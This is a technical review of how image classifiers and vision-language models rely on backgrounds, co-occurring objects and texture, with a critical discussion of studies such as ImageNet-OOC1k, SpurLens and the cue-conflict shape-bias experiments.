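The first row exaggerates the effect, because Wang and colleagues picked the photographs on which that model did best and worst. Accuracy also drops in the other rows, so the effect is not limited to that model. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison, since the two models have the same design and the same accuracy on the easy photographs. CLIP loses 4.4 points more. But Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the hard photographs, and other CLIP models probably share some of its weaknesses. Using a ResNet-50 instead might have changed the ranking.

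In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) make the more basic objection that, because these are real photographs, other things change along with an animal's background. For example, flamingos in the easy and hard groups stand in different poses. To find which errors come from the background, the researchers divided each picture into regions, hid one region at a time from a CLIP model, and measured how much the score of its chosen answer fell. They called an error background-driven if the regions that lowered the score most when hidden lay outside the animal.

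By this measure, the background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% of those in the hard group. In many more errors, the model based its answer on the animal itself but confused similar species, such as labelling a jaguar "cheetah".

This is a good reason not to read CounterAnimal's drops as pure background effects, but the measure probably misses some of the background's influence. Spotted fur might leave a model almost undecided between two cats, and grassland could then make it choose "cheetah", although the fur would still matter most. Agarwal and colleagues' own test also suggests that the measure misses some influence. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 different settings, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. Their measure attributed only 15.6% of the errors on these pictures to the background, even though they had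 set out to change the background. Either the editing also damaged the objects, or the measure undercounts the errors that the background causes.

### Backgrounds at graded distances

All of these tests sort backgrounds into a few kinds, such as usual and unusual. Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k, a dataset that places backgrounds on a scale instead, so that researchers can measure how accuracy changes as an object's surroundings become less suitable.

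The researchers started from ImageNet pictures with hand-checked outlines of the objects. For each picture, a person selected the region to erase and reran an image-filling program until the result looked right. This produced 1,137 empty backgrounds, of which 558 show nature and 533 show human surroundings such as roads, tables and rooms. The researchers also used the outlines to cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes.

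The measure of distance comes from the last layer of trained classifiers. This layer stores a list of numbers for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies these numbers with the ones it has computed for the picture and adds up the results. Classes with similar lists therefore receive similar scores on the same picture. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the lists for two classes, their dissimilarity is:

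$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. In an invented example with two numbers per class, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dissimilarity of 0.2, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dissimilarity of 1. Bersch and colleagues calculated the dissimilarity for every pair of ImageNet's thousand classes in ten networks, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the other classes by their distance from the class of the erased object. If the erased object was another bird, for example, a hen gets a low rank and a television gets a high one.

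The scale therefore ranks a background only in relation to the object that was originally in it. Two pictures of the same lawn get different rankings if one used to contain a dog and the other a lawnmower.

For the main experiment, they pasted objects onto 260 of the backgrounds, ten from each of 26 types of scene, which made 953,862 pictures. The position and size of each object were random and did not depend on the distance. They tested 35 models, including CNNs, vision transformers and a CLIP model, without further training.

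Before mixing objects and scenes, the researchers tested each alone. The models scored about 12 to 16 points lower on cut-out objects against plain black, plain white or random noise than on the original photographs. The drop was nearly the same for all three backgrounds, so it does not depend on one odd-looking backdrop, although imperfect outlines may contribute to it. The models still recognised most of the objects, so they relied mainly on the object but gained something from the scenery.

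When six representative models classified the empty backgrounds, with the 13.3% accuracy mentioned earlier, about a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one. That share was 2.9% when Bersch and colleagues shuffled the labels. A background can therefore suggest that the image shows a bird even when it doesn't identify the exact species.

When they combined objects and backgrounds, accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models. From the 25 nearest ranks to the 25 furthest, the models lost 9 to 19 points, with an average of 14.5. This loss should not be added to the 12 to 16 points above, because it is measured relative to accuracy on pasted pictures rather than original photographs.

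Pasting objects onto backgrounds can introduce differences unrelated to the scenery, and Bersch and colleagues checked for several. Object size and position were about the same at every distance. The difficulty of the objects was a bigger problem, because some cut-outs are hard to classify on any background. If these appear more often at large distances, accuracy will fall even if the background has no effect. After the researchers adjusted for the average difficulty of each object and each background, the mean accuracy loss shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points, but every model still showed a loss. Differences in colour and brightness along the pasted edges explained almost none of the loss.

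The fall in accuracy shows that many models depend on scenery to a similar degree and in a similar way. It does not by itself establish a shortcut in the strict sense, because a model can misclassify an object on an unusual background without predicting the class associated with that background.

### Evidence that the final answer leaves out

Bersch and colleagues also looked for the point inside a vision transformer where recognition fails. The network they studied most closely, a ViT-B/16, splits an image into 196 patches and adds a class token, an extra list of numbers that gathers information from the patches in every layer. The network bases its answer on this token alone. Using a technique called the logit lens, the researchers also applied the network's final classification step to each patch to see which class would score highest there.

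The network classified 57.2% of 75,000 pasted pictures correctly. It got another 14.1% wrong even though at least 20 patches favoured the right class. Bersch and colleagues call these cases, about a third of all errors, "found but lost". In the remaining errors, fewer than 20 patches favoured the right class.

The number of patches that favour the right class grows from layer to layer, rising from about 2 to 142 in the clearest successes. Since the objects cover only about a tenth of the picture on average, most of those 142 patches show scenery, and they favour the object's class because patches exchange information. In the found-but-lost cases, the number reached only about 54. The class token in these cases moved towards the right class until the second-to-last layer, then moved away in the last layer, while the patches continued to favour the object more strongly.

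The right class was among the network's five highest-scoring answers in 98.7% of these errors, and typically in second place. When few patches had favoured the object, the right class was in the top five only 37% of the time.

To test whether the lost information was still usable, the researchers wrote a simple rule that sometimes replaces the network's first answer with its second. It does so when three conditions hold:

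- The scores of the two answers are close.
- The patches that favour the second answer lie closer together than those that favour the first, as they would if they came from one object.
- The two classes are not near neighbours on the distance scale.

The rule corrected 4,705 errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 points. But the researchers chose its thresholds on the same pictures, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. With the same thresholds, four other vision transformers gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points. One has no class token and averages its patches instead, so the problem is not limited to models with a class token.

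This explains only part of the background effect. As distance grew, most of the additional errors were cases in which few patches favoured the object, so a better final step could not have corrected them. The analysis also covers only vision transformers, and Bersch and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause of the failure in the last layer.

### Is the distance measure circular?

The experiment predicts image classifiers' mistakes using distances computed from the weights of ten such classifiers. Eight of those ten were also among the 35 tested, so the steady decline might reflect how the distance scale was built more than anything about scenery.

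If the overlap were responsible, the eight networks that helped to define the scale should show the steepest decline. They lost 15.4 points on average, compared with 17.2 for close relatives that had not contributed and 13.3 for models from unrelated families. Bersch and colleagues also measured distance with one network's weights at a time. The contributing networks other than ResNet-101 lost 11.4 points on the scale made from their own weights and 11.1 on those made from other networks' weights. ResNet-101 lost 24.3 points on its own scale and 10.9 on the others, but the other 34 models also lost 20.5 points on ResNet-101's scale, so that scale seems to produce larger losses in models generally.

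The researchers then built scales from DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE, three networks trained on unlabelled pictures. They left these networks unchanged and trained only a new final layer on ImageNet's classes. They also tried measures that involve no classifier, such as how similar two classes' pictures are according to DINOv2.

| Source of the distances | Change in accuracy from nearest to furthest (points) |
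|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classifiers | −14.5 |
| DINOv1 with a new final layer | −8.1 |
| DINOv2 with a new final layer | −10.2 |
| MAE with a new final layer | −12.5 |
| DINOv2, closest matching pictures | +2.2 |

With the last measure, accuracy first fell and then rose again. Accuracy also followed a U-shaped curve with distances between classes in WordNet, the dictionary-like database from which ImageNet takes its categories. With distances between class names in CLIP's text encoder, accuracy fell and then recovered in most models.

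These controls largely answer the narrow objection, because a model's decline does not depend on its own weights being used to build the scale. A broader objection remains, because every scale that produced a steady decline came from a layer trained to separate ImageNet's classes, and the measures without such a layer did not produce one. Bersch and colleagues reply that this is the relevant kind of distance, because the experiment tests which of two classes a classifier favours when object and background conflict. That is reasonable, but the result is then narrower than the paper's subtitle, *Object Recognition Declines Monotonically with Semantic Distance*, suggests. Recognition declines with the distance between classes as classifiers represent them, and nobody has yet tested whether people would arrange the classes in the same way.

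### Why nature interferes more than human surroundings

The steady decline is an average over 260 backgrounds. Accuracy tended to fall as the objects became more distant for 184 of them, but it tended to rise for the other 76. The backgrounds with the strongest falls were mostly nature scenes, while human surroundings were more common among those with weak or reversed effects.

Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes look more alike than indoor scenes and appear with a smaller range of objects. Open sea, for instance, tends to appear with fish, seabirds and boats, but not toasters. A table or a living-room floor can hold almost anything, so it is weaker evidence for any particular class. This would explain why a cluttered room interferes less with classification.

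The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and their data do not settle it. Human surroundings did not have a wider choice of objects, because the researchers paired every background with the same 918 classes. The object library is also fairly even, with 49.3% human-made and 46.4% natural objects. But nobody rated how plausible each object was in each scene. With such ratings, the researchers could check whether a toaster on a beach causes more errors than an equally distant object that people do take to the beach.

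## Objects that appear together

A co-occurring object is a separate object that often appears in the same picture as the labelled one. Skis usually appear with a skier, and a computer mouse with a keyboard. A classifier can learn to treat the co-occurring object as evidence for the labelled one, just as it can with the background.

### Companion, background or part

A co-occurring object lies outside the outline of the object being classified, so it counted as background in the experiments on backgrounds. Unlike the rest of the background, it can be removed without changing the scene, as a kettle can be removed from a kitchen but grass can't be removed from a meadow. Some cases fall in between, such as trees in a forest, where one can be removed but not all of them.

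It can also be hard to tell whether something is an object's companion or part of it. A horse is complete without a bridle, so the bridle is a companion, but a bicycle without handlebars is missing a part. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What's Not There*, used the language model GPT-4 to make this distinction for hundreds of pairs. They asked it whether the companion could exist without the object, whether it was part of the object, and whether nearly all examples of one came with the other. Their instructions classed a handlebar as part of a bicycle and a collar as separate from a dog.

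The filter mistakenly accepted "turbine" as an object that co-occurs with airplanes and "mirror" as one that co-occurs with motorcycles, though most people would call these parts. A picture may show no turbine because the airplane is far away. If a model fails on that picture, the reason may be that a core feature of the airplane isn't visible, rather than that a co-occurring object is absent.

### The two errors

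*Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of microwaves and refrigerators, which often appear in the same kitchens. A classifier that has linked the two may report a refrigerator in a kitchen that has only a microwave. It may also miss a microwave outdoors or in a room with no refrigerator.

Testing a classifier on pictures of the companion object alone shows whether it reports objects that are absent, and testing it on pictures of the object alone shows whether it misses objects that are present. Both tests are needed because a classifier can make one error without the other. For example, the earlier classifier that answered "cow" only when it detected both a cow and grass would miss a cow without grass, but would not report a cow when it detected only grass.

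### Skis without skiers

Singh and colleagues mainly studied objects that classifiers miss. They used COCO-Stuff, a collection of pictures of everyday scenes, each labelled with whichever of 171 categories it contains. A classifier trained on it gives a separate probability for each category, so it can detect both a person and skis in the same picture. The training set has 2,180 pictures of skis with a person and 29 of skis without one, according to Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, who rebuilt the whole study from scratch.

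To find the pairs with the strongest dependence, Singh and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and calculated a ratio for each object $b$ and possible companion $z$:

$$\text{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in pictures with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in pictures with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

If the network gave skis an average probability of 0.8 beside a person and 0.2 without one, the ratio would be 4. This ratio compares predictions for skis with and without a person, so a high value does not show that skis make the network report a person. The researchers considered only companions that appeared with the object reasonably often, and kept the 20 pairs with the highest ratios.

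They scored the network by mean average precision, which is 100 when it ranks every picture containing an object above every picture without it. For the 20 objects, the network scored 66.2 when the companion was present and 24.5 when it was absent. Kim and colleagues got nearly the same result, 65.0 and 23.9.

Part of this large gap comes from how the score is calculated. The test set has 984 pictures of skis with a person, 9 of skis alone and 39,511 without skis, and both scores count false detections from the same 39,511. Suppose a hypothetical network finds two thirds of the skis whether or not a person is there, and wrongly detects skis in 40 of the pictures without them. With people present, 656 of its 696 detections are right, or 94%. With people absent, only 6 of 46 are right, or 13%. The network doesn't depend on people at all, but its precision is much lower without them because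 the test set has so few pictures of skis alone.

Retraining gives better evidence because the test pictures stay the same. The last layer of a ResNet-50 describes each picture with 2,048 numbers, which Singh and colleagues split into two halves. When a training picture showed an object without its companion, they replaced one half with its average over recent pictures, so that the picture trained only the other half. They also gave such pictures extra weight. All other pictures trained both halves as usual.

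This raised the score for objects alone from 24.5 to 28.8 and left the score for objects with companions almost unchanged, at 66.0. The score for skis alone rose by 24.2 points, so the original network had missed some skis that a network of the same design could learn to recognise. Kim and colleagues reproduced the overall gain on COCO-Stuff, but found that it disappeared without the extra weighting.

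Multiplying the weight of the rare pictures by ten gave an even better score for objects alone, 30.4, but lowered the score for objects with their companions to 60.8. The rare pictures are also hard for reasons besides the missing companion. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without riders appear from more varied viewpoints, and that their method still failed on some objects that were small or badly lit.

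### The elephant in the living room

Two years earlier, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, added an out-of-place object to images to test object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. The detector also stopped finding a cup and a book, and changed a chair's label to "couch", even when the elephant did not overlap them.

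The researchers then moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in small steps. By a fairly loose criterion, the pasted object changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. The figure fell to 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original ones. Most, but not all, of the effect therefore came from covering the original objects.

The remaining effect may also have causes other than learned associations between objects. Pasting creates abrupt edges that real photographs lack. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap a more confident one, so removing one box can restore another and lead to further changes. A few cases do seem to reflect learned associations. When the researchers copied a cow to a spot near a television, the detector labelled the cow's foot "remote".

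Rosenfeld and colleagues showed more directly that pixels outside an object can change the label a detector gives it. One detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". The label stayed the same when they blanked everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat. Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed the label to "dog". Because random noise is not a co-occurring object, the experiment does not show that the detector had learned which objects appear together.

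### Companions in ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues collected pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds, which can be used to test for the opposite error, where a classifier reports an object that isn't there. A co-occurring object can cause this error even if it is absent from most of the training pictures. A feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures, and part of one is visible in another 15%.

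Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that such a cue causes. In the first, the classifier assigns a class to a picture that shows none of ImageNet's thousand classes, as when it labels an empty feeder "hummingbird". In the second, two classes share the cue, and the classifier picks the one that appears with it more often. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". Ordinary test accuracy can reveal the second kind of error, because ImageNet's test pictures include fountains, but it will usually not reveal the first.

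Networks pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet were better at distinguishing these pictures from real examples, perhaps because that version has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, though larger training sets also differ in many other ways. Some classes remained strongly affected, including "flagpole", where the cue is a US flag.

The researchers also tried subtracting the contribution of known spurious cues from a network's class scores. For the ResNet-50 they had used to find the cues, the separation score rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 points. They consider some of the lost accuracy undeserved because, in classes such as "puck", standard cropping often removes the object from the test picture, and the network had been classifying those pictures correctly from the surroundings.

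Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) analysed 962 models in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* to estimate how many ordinary ImageNet errors involve co-occurring objects. Using annotations that list several objects per picture, they found 1,019 pairs of classes that appeared together more than once, excluding pairs of closely related classes, such as two kinds of brass instrument. If a model predicts a class that is absent from the picture but paired with one that is present, their program can count the error as a spurious correlation. In one case, a model labelled a picture of a ski mask and mountains "ski", although it contained no skis.

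For the best models, the program attributed up to 15% of errors on human-made objects to these pairs. The share was much smaller for animals and other organisms, where models mostly confuse similar species. The program checks for milder explanations first, so an error that could be a mix-up between similar classes does not count as a spurious correlation.

The 15% is a rough figure because a known pair does not prove that the companion caused the error. Peychev and colleagues compared their program's results with those of an expert panel that had explained 378 errors made by one vision transformer. The panel attributed 52 errors to spurious correlations and the program labelled 31 that way, but only 7 errors were in both groups. The program misses cases partly because it checks only for companions that are themselves ImageNet classes, which excludes bird feeders. It also does not count errors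 in which a model misses an object because its companion is absent.

### When the "wrong" answer is a second label

ImageNet gives each picture one label, although roughly a fifth of its pictures show more than one of its categories. Peychev and colleagues reproduce a picture labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. "Barn" is therefore a correct answer too, but a model that gives it gets no credit, and someone looking only at the score might conclude that the model had used the barn as a shortcut to the wrong answer. Missing labels of this kind explain up to 60% of some models' apparent errors.

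This is a serious objection to any study that infers a shortcut from ImageNet's original labels. It does not undermine the 15% figure, because Peychev and colleagues removed correct second labels before looking for spurious correlations. It also does not explain the bird feeder result, since those pictures contain no hummingbirds.

Single labels can also hide a bias that models learn from the dataset. The most accurate models make fewer of these apparent errors than moderately accurate ones, and Peychev and colleagues attribute this to models learning which of several objects ImageNet tends to label. Such a model may answer "ox" for the farm picture because the dataset's labels usually name the animal, even if it recognises the barn equally well.

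COCO labels several objects per picture, which removes most of the difficulty, but its annotators missed some objects. Hosseini and colleagues left keyboards, dining tables and sports balls out of one experiment because they are often unlabelled in COCO's pictures.

### Companions and vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer a direct question, such as whether a picture contains a hummingbird, so it doesn't have to pick the nearest of a thousand names. Hosseini and colleagues asked four such models about the pictures that Neuhaus and colleagues had collected. The models wrongly answered yes for 3.2% to 12.5% of these pictures, compared with 0.3% to 2.2% of random ImageNet pictures. These errors can't be due to the lack of a "bird feeder" category. But the pictures had already fooled other networks, so the rates would probably be lower for pictures of feeders in general.

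Hosseini and colleagues also built SpurLens, a program that searches for new cues. It first has GPT-4 propose 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a target, such as a fire hydrant, and filters them with questions like those about handlebars and collars. A detector that accepts any object name then scores every picture for each cue. SpurLens takes the 50 or 100 highest-scoring pictures and as many of the lowest-scoring, and asks the model three versions of a yes-or-no question about whether the target is in the picture.

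The difference in "yes" answers measures how much recognition depends on the cue when all the pictures contain the target, and how often the cue makes the model report an absent target when none of them do. SpurLens keeps the cue with the largest difference for each target. People also reviewed the detector's results and discarded unreliable cues, although the researchers call the method automatic.

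The paper's revised version adds Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026. These are the results on COCO, averaged over its categories:

| Model | Target recognised, with cue | Target recognised, without cue | False sightings, with cue | False sightings, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
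| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5 has the smallest gaps here, but on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it reported objects that weren't there 18.8% of the time when the cue was present, compared with 12.1% for Qwen2-VL.

The recognition gaps exaggerate the effect of co-occurring objects, because SpurLens picks the largest of many differences and some would be large by chance. To estimate how much chance contributes, Hosseini and colleagues sorted the pictures at random 16 times and kept the largest gap. For the four older models, this produced gaps of 8.4 to 10.6 points on COCO, more than half as large as those SpurLens found. On a smaller set of 15 ImageNet classes, Qwen2-VL's gap was 5.9 points with SpurLens and 5.3 with random sorting.

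The individual cues are often plausible. For all five models, the strongest recognition cue for a dog was a collar, and for a horse a saddle. The models' recognition rate was 14 to 30 percentage points lower for dogs without a visible collar and 8 to 11 points lower for horses without a saddle. But these comparisons use different photographs, and a dog whose collar is visible is probably close to the camera, so some of the drop may come from dogs that are small or partly hidden. Many of the other cues are background, such as a road for cars or a court for tennis rackets, so the averages do not isolate the effect of co-occurring objects.

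Some of the false sightings may be correct answers. For four of the five models, the strongest cue for an absent cup was tea, which in photographs is nearly always in a cup. Mustard was the strongest cue for an absent sandwich, also in four models. COCO labels hot dogs separately, so the models may have counted a hot dog as a sandwich. A bird feeder that makes LLaVA report a bird is a more convincing example of a false sighting, and it matches what Neuhaus and colleagues found in ordinary classifiers.

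In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues withheld the patches containing the target from the model's image encoder. Three models still reported the target in 35% to 40% of COCO pictures with the strongest cue, and in 15% to 16% of those without that cue. These rates are much higher than in the table, perhaps because everything else that usually accompanies the target was still in the picture. Pictures with missing patches are also unlike the models' usual input. Two of the three models sometimes reported objects even in a black picture.

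Warning the models about misleading cues did not solve the problem. When the prompt told them to look for key details and beware of misleading backgrounds, LLaVA's rate of false sightings on the bird-feeder type of picture rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking LLaVA to describe the picture first lowered the rate to 5.6%, but it then recognised only 72.0% of real targets without their usual cues, down from 85.2%.

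Instructions may have little effect because some of the dependence arises before the image reaches the language model. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's image encoder, without the language model. These classifiers also did worse without the usual cues, on average by about as much as the full model. The gaps for individual classes were only loosely correlated with the full model's (0.25), so the encoder's bias does not fully determine which objects the full model misses.

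## Texture

Texture is a surface pattern that repeats over short distances, such as fur, scales, brickwork or knitted wool. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning that measurements such as average contrast are about the same throughout the region. By this definition, a wall of a hundred bottles is a texture, but a single bottle is not, because its neck differs from its base.

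### Colour, fine shape and noise

Texture is hard to separate from colour and from fine shape. A tiger's coat has orange and black stripes, and copying the pattern onto another object usually copies the orange too. Up close, each scale of a snake has its own outline, but from a few metres away the scales blend into a surface, so they can count as shape or as texture depending on the distance.

Image noise, such as the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, repeats across a picture much as fur does across an animal. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) and MM-SpuBench both count noise as texture. But grain is a property of the photograph, not the object. If it happens to indicate a class, it does so in the same way as the metal token that identified the hospital in the X-ray example.

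Unlike backgrounds, textures such as fur and scales are part of the object and are often real evidence of its class. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a network has to use texture to tell apart ImageNet's many dog breeds, since some of them have similar shapes, so using texture is not necessarily a mistake. Texture becomes a shortcut when a network labels an image by its pattern regardless of what the pattern covers, as when it labels a striped sofa "zebra". Texture is harder to test than background because removing a dog's coat markings removes real evidence of its breed, and a drop in accuracy may reflect only that loss.

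### The argument for a texture bias

The usual account of CNNs used to be that they assemble edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues argued that CNNs trained on ImageNet go mainly by texture instead. Their argument has four premises:

1. Small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet pictures, so nothing forces a network to learn whole shapes.
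2. CNNs cope well with pictures that have texture but no overall shape, and badly with pictures that have shape but no texture.
3. When shape and texture point to different classes, CNNs follow the texture and people follow the shape.
4. The same kind of network follows the shape if its training pictures have uninformative textures, so the preference comes from the data.

The evidence for small patches comes from Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They altered a ResNet-50 so that each of its final units covers only a small square of the picture. The resulting network, called a BagNet, scores every square separately for every class and averages the scores:

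$$\text{score}_c=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}s_c(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is the square at position $p$, $s_c$ is the evidence it gives for class $c$, and $P$ is the number of squares. Because the average does not depend on where the squares are, a picture of five loose wheels would give more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

With squares 33 pixels wide, in pictures 224 pixels wide, the network ranked the right class among its top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel squares it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

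These networks show that classifying ImageNet images hardly requires whole shapes, but they do not show that texture replaces them. Brendel and Bethge found that the squares giving the strongest evidence contained beaks for flamingos, printed letters for book jackets, and fingers in front of a greenish background for tench. A beak is a small shape rather than a texture, and the fingers are a co-occurring object because they belong to the person holding the fish.

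Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, another early CNN, on images that a program had scrambled to keep their texture but not their overall shape. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images hard to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues tested four CNNs on black silhouettes and line drawings, which keep shape but have little or no texture, and the networks did much worse than people. They noted that this could be because the networks had not been trained on such pictures. To rule that out, they needed more natural-looking images that contained both shape and texture.

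### Cue-conflict images

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. The researchers made theirs with style transfer, a technique that uses the filters of a trained CNN as a measuring device. A program first records how each filter responds at each position in a picture of, say, a cat. From a picture of elephant skin it records only how strongly each pair of filters responds together, averaged over all positions:

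$$G_{jk}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}F_{jp}\,F_{kp}$$

Here $F_{jp}$ is the response of filter $j$ at position $p$, and $P$ is now the number of positions. Averaging over positions discards location, so $G$ describes the skin's wrinkles but not the elephant's outline. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its filter responses resemble the cat's and its $G$ resembles the skin's.

Geirhos and colleagues started with pictures of 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, both drawn from the same 16 categories, which included cats, cars, clocks and knives. For man-made objects, the texture was usually a picture of many copies side by side. All four CNNs had classified every source picture correctly. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in total, and excluded from the results the 80 images whose shape and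 texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks chose among the same categories. The researchers summarised the answers with a ratio called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

The two counts are the answers that matched the image's shape category and those that matched its texture category.

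| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The shape-bias ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape category nor the texture category. A ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, but its answer matched neither category on the remaining 40% of images.

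### Where the preference comes from

To test whether the preference came from the data, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet picture the surface style of a randomly chosen painting. This left the outlines mostly intact but made the texture useless for identifying the class. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, trained and tested on the same pictures, had the right class among its top five for only 10.0% of them, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. Stylising had evidently removed most of the local clues to the class.

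Hermann and colleagues found that less artificial changes also reduce CNNs' reliance on texture. They first trained CNNs on large letters built from small copies of other letters. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so a CNN's design does not prevent it from learning shape.

They then examined data augmentation, the practice of altering training pictures at random so that the network sees more variety. Standard training crops each picture, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area. A crop that small may show a cat's fur but not its outline. Using only central crops raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a separate series, the researchers kept the random crops and added other changes one after another:

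| Training, each row adding to the one above | Shape bias | Shape chosen | Texture chosen | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
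| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The network recognised more shapes as well as fewer textures, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

The network's design mattered much less. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, which transformers use to exchange information between positions, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. Training methods that use no labels gave shape biases from 14.4% to 37.0%. Ordinary training with labels reached 40.4% when it used the same augmentation as the best of these methods.

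Hermann and colleagues also found that texture-biased networks retain a good deal of shape information that their final answers do not use. They trained simple classifiers on the output of a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, using cue-conflict images. These classifiers identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

### Three flaws in the cue-conflict test

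Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, accept that CNNs choose the texture in these images but dispute what that means. They name three flaws in the design:

- The transferred texture also carries colour and small shapes, such as the parts of a chair.
- Style transfer covers the whole frame, background included, so the texture occupies more of the picture than the object does.
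- The icons that people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The original paper offers some support for the objection about the background. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images.

The icons affect only the human result, and they may matter less than how hard the textures are to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both categories in cue-conflict images. They named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. Some people in the original experiment may have answered "cat" because they could not tell that the skin was an elephant's.

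### Suppressing texture and shape

Burgert and colleagues used suppression tests instead of cue conflict. They weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories and showed altered and unaltered versions to 20 people, who chose from written names instead of icons. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. To disrupt shape, they cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the object's overall shape, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up the shape of its parts, which the paper calls local shape.

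The table gives accuracy as a share of the same observer's accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 76% | 80% | 22% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% |
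| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when images lost much of their texture, but only 28% when they lost local shape. Longer training with more varied augmentation raised the 28% to 62%. MobileNetV3 was also trained with a modern recipe but kept only 22% without local shape, so training does not fully explain the differences between models.

The six-by-six result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a ResNet-50 works like a BagNet. Each piece is about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the squares that a BagNet uses to classify most of ImageNet, and shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece unchanged. A network that only added up evidence from small patches should have lost much less accuracy.

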